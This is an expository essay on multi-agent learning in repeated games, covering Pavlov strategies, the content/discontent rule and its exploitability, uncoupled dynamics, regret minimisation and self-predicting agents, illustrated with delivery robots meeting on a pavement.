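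A smaller ε makes the players more selective about the outcome they settle on, but slower to settle. ε must be about one in 100 million for them to be 20 times as likely to settle at once on mutual cooperation as on the two one-sided outcomes combined. At that value, both players would settle after only about one in 2.6 million rounds of mutual cooperation.

The problem gets worse with more players. Suppose ten discontent robots each have two actions, and the best combination gives each a payoff of 0.6. They find that combination by chance in one round out of 1,024 on average. When they do, and ε is 0.01, the probability that all ten settle at once is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million.

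A bad outcome also lasts about as long as a good one. With two players and c = 3, each settled player experiments about once in a million rounds, so a pair keeps the same outcome for about 500,000 rounds. For two robots that meet ten times a day, this is about 137 years.

Demski recognised that convergence would be very slow. He suggested using a moderate ε in practice, accepting that the players may settle on something worse. He also considered telling each player in advance what payoff it could reasonably expect, so that it would settle once it got that much. But in an asymmetric game, a reasonable payoff depends on some notion of fairness, such as Nash's bargaining solution, and the designer can't calculate it without knowing who the players are and what they want.

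Payoffs on a street also vary for reasons unrelated to other players, and each change can make a settled robot discontent. *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances* (2016) extends the theorem to payoffs with random disturbances, provided the disturbances are independent from round to round. Rain that slows every robot for a whole afternoon doesn't meet this condition.

### Players who don't follow the rule

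A patient bully can exploit a robot that uses the content/discontent rule. Suppose again that ε = 0.01 and c = 3, and that the bully normally defects.

1. The discontent robot cooperates half the time, gets 0, and settles on this with probability 0.01. The other half of the time it defects, gets 0.2, and settles on this with probability 0.025.
2. If it settles on defection, the bully cooperates once and then defects again. The changes in the robot's payoff almost always make it discontent, and the bully starts again.
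3. After about 200 rounds on average, the robot settles on cooperating for a payoff of 0.
4. The bully then gets the highest payoff in nearly every round until the robot experiments, about a million rounds later.

The bully can do all this by watching only its own payoffs.

Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, found that a player can gain by departing from the rule and being pickier than the others about when to settle. If it replaces the exponent 1 − u with b(1 − u), using a larger b than everyone else, its payoff counts for more in determining where the group settles. If its b is twice as large, its payoff counts double. With the original payoffs, mutual cooperation then scores 3 + 2 × 3 = 9, and the outcome where only the picky player defects scores 0 + 2 × 5 = 10, so the other player ends up cooperating with a defector.

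They also showed that the problem affects every other rule that uses only a player's own past actions and payoffs and leads to the highest total payoff in every interdependent game. If a player follows such a rule but feeds it false payoffs, the other players can't distinguish the cheat from an honest player in a different game, so the group reaches the outcome with the highest total under the false payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, a cheat might enter 0.9, 0.02, 0.01 and 0 instead. The false total is 0.52 for mutual cooperation and 0.9 when only the cheat defects, so the rule leads to the outcome that gives the cheat 0.8.

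A player without any plan can also disrupt the group. If one player acts at random, the others never settle under the content/discontent rule, and every combination of actions is equally common in the long run. If one always takes the same action, the others may no longer all affect each other's payoffs. In one of Shah and Marden's examples, player 3 always takes the same action, and player 1 gets 0 from action A and 0.1 from action B whatever player 2 does. Whether A is better for the group depends on how much player 2 could gain from it. But player 1's payoffs don't change with that gain, so no rule based only on those payoffs can always choose correctly.

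Such an outcome isn't always clearly a failure. When a player in the prisoner's dilemma always cooperates, the content/discontent rule leads its partner to defect, and Shah and Marden count this as a loss because the total payoff falls from 1 to 0.8. They are right if the player is a faulty robot whose owner bears the loss, but a rock has no payoff to lose, so its partner should defect. To know which outcome is best, the partner would have to know whether the other player is an agent, which it can't learn from its own payoffs.

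People respond differently to exploitative partners. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), people played against strategies designed to take an unfair share of the gains from cooperation. In theory, such strategies outperform any partner that adapts to them. They did beat every human opponent, but they earned less than generous strategies because people refused to cooperate fully, at some cost to themselves. A robot that watches only its own payoffs couldn't respond this way, because it can't see that its partner is taking an unfair share.

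Some payoff-based rules may be harder to exploit. In *Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing*, Crandall and Goodrich study an algorithm that settles for a good enough payoff instead of seeking the best one. They report that it learns to cooperate with copies of itself in a social dilemma without letting selfish agents exploit it. This is compatible with Shah and Marden's result, which concerns rules that must maximise the total payoff in every interdependent game.

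### What players can learn without knowing each other's goals

Game theorists call a learning rule uncoupled if it doesn't use the other players' payoff functions, though it may use their observed actions. A completely uncoupled rule uses only the player's own past actions and payoffs. Pavlov and the content/discontent rule are completely uncoupled.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no uncoupled process of a certain kind always reaches a Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one. One of their examples has three players in a ring, each of whom wants to choose differently from the next. In the only equilibrium, everyone picks each of two actions half the time. Suppose an uncoupled process always led to equilibrium in this game and in others with slightly different payoffs. The argument then runs as follows:

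1. Imagine that player 1 drifts to 51 per cent on one action while the others stay at 50. In a slightly different game this is the equilibrium, and only player 3's payoffs differ.
2. In that game, the process must stand still at this point, so player 1 doesn't adjust.
3. Player 1's rule doesn't use player 3's payoffs, so player 1 doesn't adjust in the original game either.
4. The same argument applies to the other two players. None of them corrects its own drift when the others are in place, and Hart and Mas-Colell show that such a process can't be stable at the equilibrium.

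The theorem covers smooth adjustment without randomness or memory of earlier play. Players who experiment at random and remember a little can do better. Hart and Mas-Colell's later paper, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, shows that remembering two rounds is enough to reach an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, if the game has one. There are also positive results for completely uncoupled rules, including Dean Foster and Peyton Young's "Regret testing: learning to play Nash equilibrium without knowing you have an opponent" (2006). Marden and colleagues cite work on rules that reach efficient equilibria in nearly all finite games. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata* (2018) describes a payoff-based rule that selects efficient (payoff-dominant) equilibria in coordination games where simpler rules may not.

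These rules work largely by trying things at random until something works, so they can be slow for the same reason as the content/discontent rule. Hart and Mas-Colell remarked in 2003 that variants of exhaustive search were the only general methods for reaching a Nash equilibrium.

Uncoupled players can more easily reach a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by ignoring it. On the narrow ramp, for example, a traffic light could let one robot go, chosen by coin toss, giving each an average of 3. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half seriously, a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which some coordination must be present either in the equilibrium or in the process that leads to it.

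Players can reach correlated equilibria by minimising regret, without a shared signal such as a traffic light. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by always playing its best single action, with everyone else's moves unchanged. Some learning rules guarantee that average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the others do. A slightly stronger guarantee also covers the regret from not replacing one action with another every time the player used it. If every player uses a rule with this stronger guarantee, the frequencies of their combined actions approach the set of correlated equilibria.

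This doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, where the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection. After 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, a player has earned 300, but constant defection would have earned 500 against the same moves. The comparison assumes the partner would have cooperated anyway, as the engraved rock would. Regret minimisation doesn't need an agent pointer because it treats every other player as a device. Against a machine hard-coded with tit-for-tat, a regret minimiser ends up defecting and earns about 1 a round with hardly any regret, although steady cooperation would have earned 3.

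### Predicting oneself together with everyone else

Demski sketched another version of Pavlov that uses predictions instead of past rounds. If the player expects things to go well, it takes the action it predicts it would take, and if it expects things to go badly, it does something else. He wasn't sure the idea would be fruitful. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives a far more developed theory of agents that predict their own actions.

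They criticise standard reinforcement learning for repeating what worked before. That makes sense if the world stays the same, but other agents may be changing their behaviour too. To predict them well, an agent must consider that they are also predicting it. Most theories make this difficult because they treat the agent's own policy as separate from the world that it and the other agents predict.

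An agent in this theory instead assigns probabilities to "universes", each containing the agent and everything else. It predicts its own actions the same way it predicts its observations, and chooses the action that would lead it to expect the best outcome. It doesn't start with a list of other agents, but if another machine makes similar choices, the agent finds that universes in which their choices are correlated fit the evidence better.

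Suppose the delivery robot considers two kinds of universe. In the first kind, another machine always makes the same choice as the robot, perhaps because a company installed the same software in both. In the second, the two machines choose independently. The robot gives the first kind a probability of only 1 per cent. Both machines have so far cooperated about half the time.

1. Each round in which the choices match doubles the odds of the same-choice universe, because it makes a match certain and independence makes it 50 per cent likely.
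2. After seven matches in a row, the odds are 128 to 99, or about 56 per cent.
3. The robot now expects the other machine to make the same choice with probability 0.56 + 0.44/2 = 0.78.
4. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.78 × 3 = 2.35 on average, and defection 0.22 × 5 + 0.78 × 1 = 1.87. (We calculate with unrounded probabilities.)

The robot cooperates without checking whether the other machine is an agent. It would also cooperate with a simple device that always matched its choice, and it would again earn 3 instead of 1.

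Conitzer's twin robots could use this evidential reasoning, which decision theorists dispute for the same reason they dispute superrationality. It can also go wrong if the robot's model omits something that affects both machines' choices. For example, if both machines cooperate in dry weather and defect in the rain, their choices will match every day. But once the robot knows today's weather, its own choice gives it no further evidence about the other's. A robot whose model omits the weather would mistake the matching choices for a link between the machines.

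Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents should expect such similarities, because AI systems may come from the same base model or reach similar solutions to similar tasks. They also consider a prior that gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. The same code can describe two similar agents, so universes with similar agents have shorter descriptions. They prove that such a prior always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment.

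The theory's main guarantee applies if the agent gives some probability to the universe it lives in. Its predictions then become accurate, and a group of such agents approaches what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions that nobody takes. For example, two robots that are each convinced the other would defect no matter what might never find out that they could have cooperated.

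It is hard to ensure that the agent's hypotheses include the true universe when that universe contains other agents as sophisticated as itself. AIXI fails because it can't represent a second AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues solve this with a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that can answer questions about programs that themselves use it. Their proof therefore concerns ideal agents that no ordinary computer could run. They suggest that the theory may still help us understand AI agents built on models that predict both actions and observations.

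*Co-action provides rational basis for the evolutionary success of Pavlovian strategies* (Sasidevan and Sinha, 2016) also links this approach to Pavlov, by deriving Pavlov for two players who take the symmetry between them into account. Pavlov cooperates exactly when both players made the same move in the last round. After matching moves, the players are in the same position and can each expect the other to reason the same way, which makes cooperation the better choice. After different moves, this symmetry is gone and both defect.

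### Where the identification problem goes

Pavlov also relies on the payoff to reveal what the other player did. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, the payoff depends only on the two players' moves, so a player who defected and got 5 can tell that the other cooperated. On a pavement, the delivery robot's payoff also depends on its battery, the kerb and the weather. If it follows Pavlov and hits a pothole just after giving way to another machine, it will stop giving way. To avoid this, someone has to work out which part of the payoff came from the encounter, and that brings back part of the task of locating the other agent.

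The robot also has to decide whether to use one strategy for all its partners or a separate one for each. Suppose it meets two machines in turn, one that always defects and one that plays Pavlov and deals only with the robot. The robot also plays Pavlov, but it reacts to its latest payoff, whichever machine that payoff came from.

| Encounter | Partner | Robot's move | Partner's move | Robot's payoff |
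|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defector | C | D | 0 |
| 2 | Pavlov machine | D | C | 5 |
| 3 | Defector | D | D | 1 |
| 4 | Pavlov machine | C | D | 0 |
| 5 | Defector | D | D | 1 |
| 6 | Pavlov machine | C | D | 0 |

The last two rows then repeat indefinitely. The robot treats the Pavlov machine as the defector treated it, the Pavlov machine learns to exploit the robot, and the robot averages 0.5 per encounter. If the robot had kept a separate memory for each partner, it would have averaged 0.5 with the defector and 3 with the Pavlov machine, or 1.75 overall. To keep separate memories, it must recognise each machine when they meet again, which is the fourth job of an agent pointer.

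Responding to everybody in the same way can work. In simulations where players reacted to their last encounter without knowing whom they had met, cooperation still evolved, and the successful strategies resembled Pavlov and generous tit-for-tat. Whether the delivery robot could rely on this depends on what else is in the population, and the robot would need some way of recognising agents to find that out.

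The content/discontent rule depends on assumptions about the other players too. Its guarantee requires everyone who matters to follow the same rule, so devices or people that don't follow it can invalidate the guarantee. The constant c must exceed the number of players, so the designer needs an upper limit on that number. The result also depends on how each player scales its payoffs. For example, if an operator has three robots that each report the firm's payoff, that payoff gets triple weight.

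The designer of a wind farm can meet many of these requirements by installing the rule in every turbine and checking that it works, which amounts to identifying the players in advance. Nobody controls all the machines on the pavement. The delivery robot can use Pavlov there without classifying anyone as an agent or working out their goals, but it can't tell from its payoffs alone whether the others are using a rule that will bring them back to cooperation.
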